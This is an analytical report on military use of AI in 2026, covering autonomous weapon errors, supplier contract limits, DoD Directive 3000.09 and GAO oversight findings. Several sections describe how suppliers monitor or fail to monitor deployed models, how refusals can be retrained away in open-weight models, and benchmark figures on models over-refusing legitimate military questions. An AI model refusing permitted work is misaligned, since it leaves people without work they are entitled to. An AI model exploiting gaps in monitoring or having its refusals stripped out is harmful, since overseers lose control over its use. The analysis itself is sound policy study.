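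Albergotti similarly argues that at Minab, a program that compared old and new satellite images, or simply searched the internet, might have found the school. He compares this to self-driving cars, which on balance have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though each accident attracts great attention. Regulators can compare those cars' crashes with miles driven, but armed forces publish no count of correct and mistaken autonomous attacks, so nobody outside them can make the same comparison for weapons.

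Most of this evidence also concerns machines that defend against missiles, warn pilots or check people's work. It gives good reason to use AI to review targets, where a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. The case for letting a weapon find and attack vehicles in a town is much weaker, because a false alarm there may kill civilians.

A lower error rate also would not guarantee fewer deaths. If autonomy halved the share of strikes that were mistaken but let armed forces carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half. This concern is realistic, since American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in one campaign. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Patriot inquiry two decades earlier and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't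 get them". Precise autonomous weapons can reduce harm if their buyers want them to, but buyers can also use that precision to strike more targets.

### Senator Gallego's warning

Besides killing people, mistaken attacks can limit where a military is able to operate. On 12 June 2026, a week after NSPM-11 ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights. An adversary who understood this would have a reason to provoke an incident by manipulating a weapon that DoD had fielded too quickly.

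Suppose an American battery protects an airbase in an allied country. An enemy who knows how the battery classifies threats could jam the IFF replies of the host's own aircraft, or send false signals that make one of them look like a missile. If the battery shot the aircraft down, the host's government would come under pressure to expel the Americans, and the enemy could close the airbase without attacking it. The Tornado met the Patriot's criteria by accident, so it is reasonable to fear that an enemy could make another aircraft meet them on purpose.

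Gallego's letter does not cite a case in which an adversary has done this. The plot could also backfire if the host discovered who was behind it. But the diplomatic part of his warning has a precedent. In November 2011 American aircraft mistakenly killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts. Pakistan closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan for seven months and made the United States leave Shamsi air base. No autonomous weapon was involved, and Pakistan did not need proof of bad intent to respond this way.

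Gallego asked Hegseth six sets of questions, with answers due by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including by troops acting on AI target recommendations, and whether DoD had assessed this kind of sabotage. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, DoD's new organisation for such weapons, had its own staff for preventing civilian harm. His argument gives commanders a selfish reason to want strong safeguards, which may persuade officials who are unmoved by appeals about foreign civilians. It also weakens the claim that speed always favours the side that moves first, since an enemy that can trick a weapon partly controls it.

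### What the cases can establish about cause

Humans approved the attack on the Tornado and the strikes in Gaza and Iran, so these cases cannot show how often a weapon would make mistakes if nobody approved its targets. They also do not prove that either the human or the machine should be removed, though supporters and opponents of autonomy sometimes cite them as proof.

The human check added nothing when the Patriot fired at the Tornado or when the school in Minab was hit, but removing it would not have saved anyone. A fully automatic Patriot would also have fired, because the aircraft met every criterion. An autonomous missile that took its targets from the same database would also have hit the school. The reviewers lacked a second source of information, and in Minab they also lacked the time or the willingness to use one. Civilian deaths, in Lewis's experience, often came from "false assumptions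 that go unchallenged", and a machine working from the same assumptions will act on them faster.

The public record is also biased against human judgement. Journalists investigate when a reviewer approves a wrong target and people die, but usually nobody outside the unit hears about a reviewer who notices a playground in a satellite image and cancels the strike. Cases where software correctly rejects a target usually go unreported too. Without a count of the mistakes that people and machines caught, nobody can calculate how many lives either kind of check saves. The repository of near misses in the Senate committee's draft defence bill would be a start, provided that units report the strikes they called off as well as the ones that went wrong.

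## Whether a supplier's limits hold after the AI has been delivered

The terms on which DoD used Claude always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. In its August order, the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that this limit was "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and had no direct view of how DoD used the model, so it could not check compliance.

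Besides writing contract terms, a supplier can train its model to refuse, host the model itself, monitor requests, place its own staff with the customer and withhold updates. Most of these methods are much weaker on a classified network than on the public internet.

### What the company can see and do

A contract term helps only if the supplier learns of a breach. According to Fortune (2026), Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir, which ran the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud. Both companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so its terms bound the military indirectly. An analyst using Maven worked in Palantir's software, and Anthropic did not see the analyst's screen or what the software sent to Claude. If a unit had connected the model to a weapon, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from Palantir, DoD or the press.

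Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even when it runs without a connection to the supplier. But suppliers relax them for customers they trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security work, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. That was sensible, but refusals give little protection against misuse by an official customer if the supplier removes them when that customer complains.

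A company that hosts its own model has more power over its use, because it can filter requests and cut off service. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack", a set of protections that OpenAI runs around the model. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model on an "edge device", such as a computer inside the weapon, which the agreement does not cover. Defense One (2026) agrees that today's leading models are unusable in such weapons because they need a cloud connection.

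Cloud hosting is an obstacle to using a model on a drone that has lost its radio link. But a drone that still has a link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre, so cloud hosting blocks only the less likely route to an autonomous weapon. Cutting off service would stop either use, but NSPM-11 now tells agencies to make sure that no company can do that to a system troops depend on.

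Monitoring could at least reveal a breach. Claude Gov's monitor records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By contrast, OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, which label requests by type, and expects them to help it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. A classifier may well catch a request to plan a strike, but it cannot follow the answer after it leaves the model, so it cannot detect whether a ranked list of twenty vehicles goes to an officer or a drone.

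OpenAI also sends engineers with security clearances to help the government and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop". These people can notice things a classifier misses, such as an officer who approves every proposed target without looking. But they see only the projects DoD lets them into, and secrecy rules would stop them from describing a breach to colleagues without clearance or to the public. Their job is also to make the system useful. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that under the 2025 contracts company engineers work "in lockstep" with the department.

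Withholding updates is the slowest way for a supplier to enforce its limits. In March the government's lawyers warned that Anthropic might disable its technology or "preemptively alter" the model's behaviour during operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company denied having such access. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

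That left the supplier with control only over future versions. The difference between the current model and the next matters a great deal to a supplier that wants to enforce a limit, though Judge Katsas suggested at the May hearing that it hardly mattered which one posed the danger, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Withholding the next version puts pressure on the customer over months, but it cannot stop an attack planned for tonight. It also penalises every user of the model for what one unit did.

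### A limit that depends on DoD policy

OpenAI published part of its classified agreement on 28 February, the day after signing it. The agreement lets DoD use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The condition cancels most of the promise, because neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each target. An autonomous weapon that had passed DoD's own review would probably not breach the clause.

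The limit also changes when the policy does. If DoD required an officer to approve every target for a certain type of drone, OpenAI's model could not direct that drone alone. If DoD later dropped the requirement, the contract would allow that use the next day, without an amendment or OpenAI's consent. This could easily happen, since the president ordered an update of the directive in June.

OpenAI rejects this reading. It maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reply that the published text does not do this. Courts judge an act by the law in force when it takes place. Parties who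 want to keep the old rules write a "freezing clause", which names the date whose law applies, and the published text has none.

They rely partly on a 1996 Supreme Court case about failing savings banks. Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The contracts required the banks to follow "all applicable statutes", which the court took to include statutes passed later. But that case and most of the others they cite concern whether a contract can stop Congress from changing the law. Although it cannot, DoD may still promise a supplier more than the law requires. In the savings bank case, the court held the government liable for breaking its promise, so a well-drafted freezing clause might win OpenAI some compensation, though it probably would not stop the disputed use.

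Howard and Versweyveld's argument about the wording is stronger. The only date in the weapons paragraph is that of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and it appears in the sentence about testing. OpenAI could argue that this keeps the 2023 testing standard in force, although Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence merely describes the directive. The sentence about human control has no date. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom they quote, points out that DoD can "change its own policies whenever it wants".

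The parties tightened the text on 2 March by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through purchased data, but they announced no change to the weapons clause. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, still told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson co-founded a political group that receives money from Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but the weakness of the weapons clause is visible in its text.

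### What the other suppliers agreed to

On 1 May DoD announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Hegseth that DoD had disclosed virtually nothing else about the terms. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. One of the companies said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*.

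Google appears to have kept less control than OpenAI. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) cites reporting that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

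| Supplier | Permitted use | Limit on autonomous weapons | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Whatever its special usage policy allowed | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | None over use; it could not see the monitor's scores |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Applies where law or DoD policy requires human control | Runs its own filters and claims "full discretion" over them |
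| Google | Lawful operational use | Company states a red line; wording not public | Reportedly adjusts safety settings on request |
| xAI | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |

The Intercept obtained contract records that fill in only part of this table. Apart from the 2025 prototype deals, they include only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and it is heavily redacted.

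The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) suggests that DoD wanted to change the models as well as the contracts. It describes a version of OpenAI's contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that DoD had removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version.

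DoD also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Both denials are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check them because DoD has blacked out the text of a section with the same heading in the classified contract. Even a rejected draft shows what the customer asked for. A supplier that agreed to such a term would give up the refusals trained into its model, the only safeguard that still works when the company cannot see the network.

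### What Anthropic knew about Minab

Amodei's comments on the school strike in Minab show how little a supplier may learn about the use of its product. In June he told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He still said the use would not have violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the company's principle, that "a human makes the final decision", "was obeyed here".

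Amodei could know that officers approve the targets Maven proposes even without knowing what Claude did on a particular day. The Next Web therefore goes slightly too far in objecting that a person who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether anyone obeyed the principle. But Amodei would be relying on the customer's account of its own procedures. Anthropic would have had the same information if DoD had violated the principle that morning.

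The principle is also easy to satisfy, since even a hasty approval counts. Maven used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that building Claude into Maven could reduce the role of human judgement. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not prevent that, because a person remains formally in charge.

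A supplier that cannot see how its AI is used can still ask, but other suppliers may hesitate to do so after DoD used Anthropic's reported question about the Maduro operation to help justify the designation.

### How quickly rivals took over

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that DoD had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He was largely right, as news of xAI's deal for classified systems had come out the day before and OpenAI signed on the day the deadline expired. Removing Claude took DoD about six months, so Anthropic's refusal caused delay and expense but didn't leave the department short of AI. Warren cites reports that officials hoped the May agreements would also push Anthropic to drop its objections.

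Rivals did not all want the same work, however. Before the break, xAI was the only leading laboratory to bid in a DoD contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. If the DoD can choose among suppliers, it needs only one that is willing to do the work others refuse.

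There is no public evidence that the DoD has used a model from one of Anthropic's rivals to run an autonomous weapon, and Google and OpenAI both say they rule out that use. Anthropic's stand may have helped to spread that position, because customers and employees were comparing it with OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a reason to publish its terms. So far, replacing Anthropic has weakened the wording of the limits, but nobody has shown that it changed what any weapon does.

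### What refusals cost the military

Trained refusals can stop soldiers from getting answers they legitimately need. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and common but likely to trigger a refusal. The table shows some of the results. The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or the model said it lacked the information.

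| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unusable. But one of their own models, tuned for military work, refused 96.7% of the questions, almost as many as the OpenAI model they built it on. A supplier's refusals can evidently survive training for other purposes, which makes them more durable than a contract clause but also more of an obstacle for honest customers.

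A second test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than about 1.7% of them, mostly because the questions were milder than the requests the veterans wrote. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to avoid violence, and the models only had to pick one of three answers about a rule. Even so, some models refused questions because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

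Neither figure measures how often a model refuses requests in daily military use. If one request in a hundred resembled the veterans' questions and Claude 4.5 Opus answered all the others, it would refuse about one request in 220. That would be a nuisance in an office but might be serious for a unit under fire that needs the answer at once. Both tests also used public models rather than government versions such as Claude Gov, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over its restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and DoD did not contest this.

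These refusals also do little to enforce the limit on autonomous weapons. Violent or sensitive language triggers them, so they may block a soldier who asks how terrorists plan an ambush in order to avoid one. A request to mark every truck in a photograph contains no such language, even if a drone will use the answer to select targets. Making the model refuse more often would hinder soldiers much more than it would reduce the risk of unsupervised targeting.

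### What would make the limits stronger

Common terms across companies would address replacement most directly, because DoD could not avoid a limit by switching to another model. OpenAI asked DoD to offer every laboratory the same terms it had accepted, and DoD planned a working group with leading AI companies and cloud providers. But common terms could equally be weak. DoD also wants every supplier to sign the same contract, one that permits "any lawful use", and it has more bargaining power than any single company. Competitors that agreed among themselves to refuse certain sales might also violate antitrust law.

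Even a company acting alone could strengthen its limits by drafting its contract better. It could describe the forbidden use in the contract itself, for example as selecting and attacking targets without human approval, so that a new directive would not change the meaning. It could also require contractors such as Palantir to pass the same terms on to their users and to report breaches. These changes would not hinder the military if it intends to keep its promise.

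A supplier also needs evidence that its limits are being followed. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, and DoD could let cleared auditors compare them with what the system was connected to. Heidy Khlaaf objects to companies judging their own risks, which is a good reason to use independent auditors. DoD would reasonably worry about exposing its plans, but auditors could check the records after an operation had ended.

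OpenAI has said it could terminate its contract in response to a breach, but that remedy is too blunt. Duffy observes that Anthropic assumed it too was free to walk away, and the government responded by trying to shut it out of military business altogether. A company facing that response would probably overlook a small breach. Contracts could provide smaller steps, such as suspending one connection to one weapon while an arbitrator with security clearance hears the dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), doubts that "regulation by contract" is equipped to govern autonomous weapons at all. Her doubt is partly justified, because each suggestion above depends on DoD agreeing to limits that it spent early 2026 trying to remove.

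### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer does not host these copies or monitor their use, has no staff on site, and cannot take back downloaded copies. The model's trained refusals remain at first, but someone with enough skill can retrain it to remove them. A licence can forbid military uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover a breach on a network it cannot see and then sue.

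DoD may already have this option. Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, publishes open models, although SiliconANGLE (2026) could not establish which products Nvidia's deal covers. Defense One describes start-ups that build models specifically for military use. With these, DoD would not have to accept the leading laboratories' terms.

Rivals can also choose open-weight models. By March 2026 users were downloading Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, and Duffy found that the Chinese models offered many of the same capabilities as Claude or GPT. An American company's ban does not apply to those models. As open models get closer to the best closed ones, a company's refusal to sell a capability will keep it from an armed force for less time.

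## Whether the armed forces' own checks are adequate in the near term

When DoD replaces a supplier, that company's limits no longer apply, but DoD's own rules still cover whatever it buys next. The most important of these rules is Directive 3000.09. Officials who fully followed the 2023 version would probably catch many of the faults that laboratory tests and past wars have exposed. As of late 2026, it is less certain that DoD still has enough people to apply the directive when its leaders want weapons faster.

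### Which weapons need senior approval

Michael Horowitz, who ran emerging capabilities policy at the Pentagon when the current version of the directive came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology research, so engineers can experiment with an autonomous weapon before seeking approval.

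They later need permission twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For most weapons, formal development starts after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. DoD defines fielding as any operational use, including of prototypes, so a unit cannot take an unapproved swarm into combat on the grounds that it is unfinished.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from both approvals. The best known are operator-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may select only objects as targets, not people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Non-lethal weapons that disable objects without physical force, such as a jammer that picks out drones, are also exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons with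 no autonomous mode.

Most of these exemptions are sensible, because defensive weapons must act quickly and there is usually little else nearby to hit. But they may also cover weapons that fire at objects with people inside. A Patriot battery guarding an airbase in automatic mode would probably be exempt because an aircraft counts as an object, yet the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 had a crew of two.

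Exempt weapons still have to pass tests, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals, and officials must document why the exemption applies. Under the directive, the service or agency that wants a weapon is the first to judge which category it falls into. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and planners can advise on whether the weapon needs senior approval, but only if the service asks. This matters most for the swarm that chases a scattered tank formation, because a service that called it semi-autonomous could send it through ordinary procurement, and the senior reviewers might never see it.

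### What the reviewers have to verify

Three officials must approve each weapon before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

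| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine let them do so |
| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions |
| Failures | The design makes failures and tampering less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in the data, setting and use |
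| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review also covers whether the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people or things other than targets, and the second covers whether engineers can reprogram it quickly.

Neither review requires a human to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing the area, the time limit and the kinds of target, and the weapon may then select individual targets without further approval. An officer who sent a swarm to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for ten minutes could meet the standard without seeing a picture of any vehicle before the swarm hit it. The directive avoids a single rule because whether this is appropriate depends on who else is in the valley. The drawback is that DoD can approve a weapon that Anthropic's contract would have excluded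 and still truthfully say that its policy requires human judgement.

The reviewers are senior enough to stop a project, but none is independent of the leadership that wants autonomous weapons quickly. As Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael has one of the three votes on whether a new weapon enters development. He also led the negotiations against Anthropic's limits. He favours matching autonomy to risk, so he may use his vote carefully, but someone who doubted his judgement could not appeal to an outside body.

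### The tests, and what counts as passing

The directive's testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. Testers must check the hardware and software, try to break in by cyberattack, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also show that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which in practice means decoys, camouflage and jamming. The best software in Anthropic's drone simulation did worst under those conditions.

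But the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. It requires "sufficient confidence", a standard that rises with the harm an unintended attack could do. Some flexibility is necessary, because no single figure would suit both an interceptor over the ocean and a swarm over a town. That flexibility also lets testers who are short of time run 300 trials instead of 3,000 and call the result sufficient, although 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 100. Michael's office is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Publishing even rough thresholds for each type of weapon would make it much harder to pass off inadequate testing as sufficient.

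Updates create a similar problem. After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon must go through suitable checks to make sure it has not damaged critical safety features. A new senior review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ so "substantially" that the earlier approval no longer covers them. That wording was easier to apply when a weapon's software changed every few years. Van Woerden and colleagues found that the effects of retraining an image-recognition network can vary greatly with the weather, even though retraining may look like routine maintenance. A programme manager under pressure to update every month has an incentive to treat each change as minor, even if a year's changes are substantial when taken together.

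### The waiver

DoD can skip the senior reviews in a case of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards.

However, the waiver covers only the approvals and the list of things that reviewers must verify. The testing rules and the services' duty to carry out legal reviews are in other parts of the directive, so a weapon with a waiver should still reach troops with test results and a lawyer's opinion. But no senior official would have to read them and accept the risk.

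Some waiver of this kind is reasonable. If an enemy starts sending a new type of drone against American bases, soldiers should not have to wait for three offices to agree on a defence. But a department whose leader tells it to act as if at war can treat almost anything as urgent. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, sets notification requirements for such waivers. Notification would not stop a bad waiver, but it would make overuse easier to detect by letting members of Congress see how many waivers DoD had granted in a year.

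### The rewrite due in September

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. Public sources do not show whether DoD has issued it since then, or what it changed, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are publicly known. Congress may know more, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires DoD to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

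The order gives little detail about what the new version will contain. The White House wanted the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The order's paragraph on this mentions neither the senior reviews nor the waiver. Officials could comply by adding rules for AI agents, or by cutting an approval they thought interfered with a commander's authority. Liang thought the January order on "any lawful use" implied that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints, so DoD could realistically loosen them.

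Outside analysts mostly want the directive's scope to be wider or clearer. Just Security would keep the directive's structure but tighten its definitions so that they cover AI agents and new kinds of target group. CSIS's wider definition, which includes targeting software, would subject a program like Maven to some of the scrutiny that a missile gets, and Minab suggests why this would be useful. It would also give the same few reviewers and testers far more work. Without more staff, DoD would have to review each system less thoroughly or grant more waivers.

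### What the Government Accountability Office found

The best recent evidence about how DoD applies its own AI rules is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined "Responsible AI", DoD's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The programme is based on five ethical principles from 2020, six "tenets" from a 2021 memorandum and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work.

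GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The ten included DoD's five armed services, two intelligence agencies and Special Operations Command. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full breakdown of the answers.

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
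|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The first answer is easy to misread, because an office that has found risks is doing its job. Every AI system that troops use in operations carries some risk. The four offices that had found none may have been working on harmless tools or may not have looked hard enough, and the count does not show which.

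The other two answers are more worrying. If the written requirements leave out safety, a contractor can meet all of them and still deliver an unsafe product, which officials then have to pay extra to fix. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to confirm that monitoring is in place before an autonomous weapon reaches troops. An official who does not know whether anyone will monitor the system could not assure reviewers that it is in place, though some of these projects may have been years from use, or not weapons at all.

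The small sample also limits what the survey can prove. DoD had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher, so GAO reviewed less than 3% of them. GAO warned that its results do not describe the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Most had taken "at least initial steps" towards the tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

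Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a formal instruction, so an official who departs from them breaks no rule. The requirements are stricter for autonomous weapons that need senior approval, because Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to check that each weapon is consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan. But 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished in April 2026, and reviewers can hardly check a weapon against unfinished guidance.

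Few people are assigned to finish this work. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI office, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work across DoD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a set of generative AI tools. During the gap, four parts of DoD had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council has since met again, but it has no charter, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

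Some of the obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on its classified systems, where an AI targeting system would normally run. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. The military therefore has its own reason to ask suppliers for more information. A contract that forbids a company to limit lawful uses does not help an Air Force tester understand why a model marked a bus as a target.

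DoD agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Its record on an earlier recommendation suggests that little action may follow. GAO had asked for a timeline for identifying DoD's AI workforce. DoD partly agreed, sent a plan in August 2024 that depended on extra money, and had provided nothing further by September 2025.

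Hegseth generally answers such criticism by arguing that oversight is itself a danger. In a January speech at SpaceX he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. The council did not meet in 2025, so closing it would not have sped anything up, though he has a point about a council that needs months to settle a question. GAO also notes that Responsible AI was originally meant to speed up adoption, because soldiers are more willing to use a system they trust. Hegseth's January strategy widened the term "Responsible AI" to include his demand for models without supplier limits.

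The survey took place before that strategy and before the war with Iran, so GAO's figures mostly don't reflect any effect the push for speed may have had on the checks since then.

### Fewer testers and fewer specialists in civilian harm

DoD's operational test office exists because a weapon's developers want it to succeed. Its director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and decides when an altered weapon needs new trials.

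In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff roughly in half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. DoD's request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds would follow that reduction. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The services run their own trials, so testing would continue. The main loss would be outside scrutiny of whether those trials were hard enough.

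Cheap drones make this loss more serious. Test plans need the office's approval only if the programme is a major one or the office chooses to oversee it. A small attack drone may cost too little to count as a major programme, even though a service may buy tens of thousands of them with the same software. With 46 people, the office can choose to oversee fewer such programmes. It would also have to set standards for weapons that learn from data, which is harder than checking whether a missile reaches its stated range.

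Cuts to civilian harm specialists have been even deeper, and few were still in their jobs by the time of the Minab strike. Their work is usually associated with single strikes, but a new autonomous weapon needs it earlier, when designers have to learn that farmers in a region use old army trucks, or that families shelter near a certain type of depot. At the first senior review, reviewers ask whether a weapon accounts for risks to non-targets, but the working group that supports them has no seat reserved for anyone with this expertise. The policy office could send a specialist to the group, but it no longer employs one.

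### The new command and the pressure for speed

While these offices shrink, DoD is building new ones to buy and use autonomous weapons. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the department to create a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime.

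*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memorandum of 30 November. DoD intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October. By the end of December 2026, it is to consult Congress about giving the command its own power to buy equipment and other powers that normally belong to an armed service. Under the memorandum, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation.

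The command's approved mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly, keep them affordable and win "the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. The published wording does not mention reliability or civilian harm, but few military mission statements do, so the omission proves little. Directive 3000.09 would also apply to the command as it does to every other part of DoD. A single headquarters could improve safety by collecting failure reports from all the services, so that when one unit found a fault in a targeting program, everyone who used the program would be told.

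The danger is that the same command would buy autonomous weapons, promote them and probably help decide how troops use them, and its leaders will want to show results by October 2027. It therefore needs a strong outside tester, but DoD has asked Congress to weaken the existing one.

A smaller example shows how incentives can shift without any change to the directive. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 5 November on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In it, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. That risk is real, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. But an officer who refuses a request now creates a record that superiors may question, while the article mentions no such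 record for an officer who approves one too readily. Over time, officers will probably refuse fewer requests, including some they should refuse.

The corrected memorandum also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel, and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The only explanation, in a footnote, is that DoD had removed references to that deputy. The change may only reflect who does the work, so it doesn't show that DoD abolished the review. DoD did not immediately respond when Vincent asked why it made the change.

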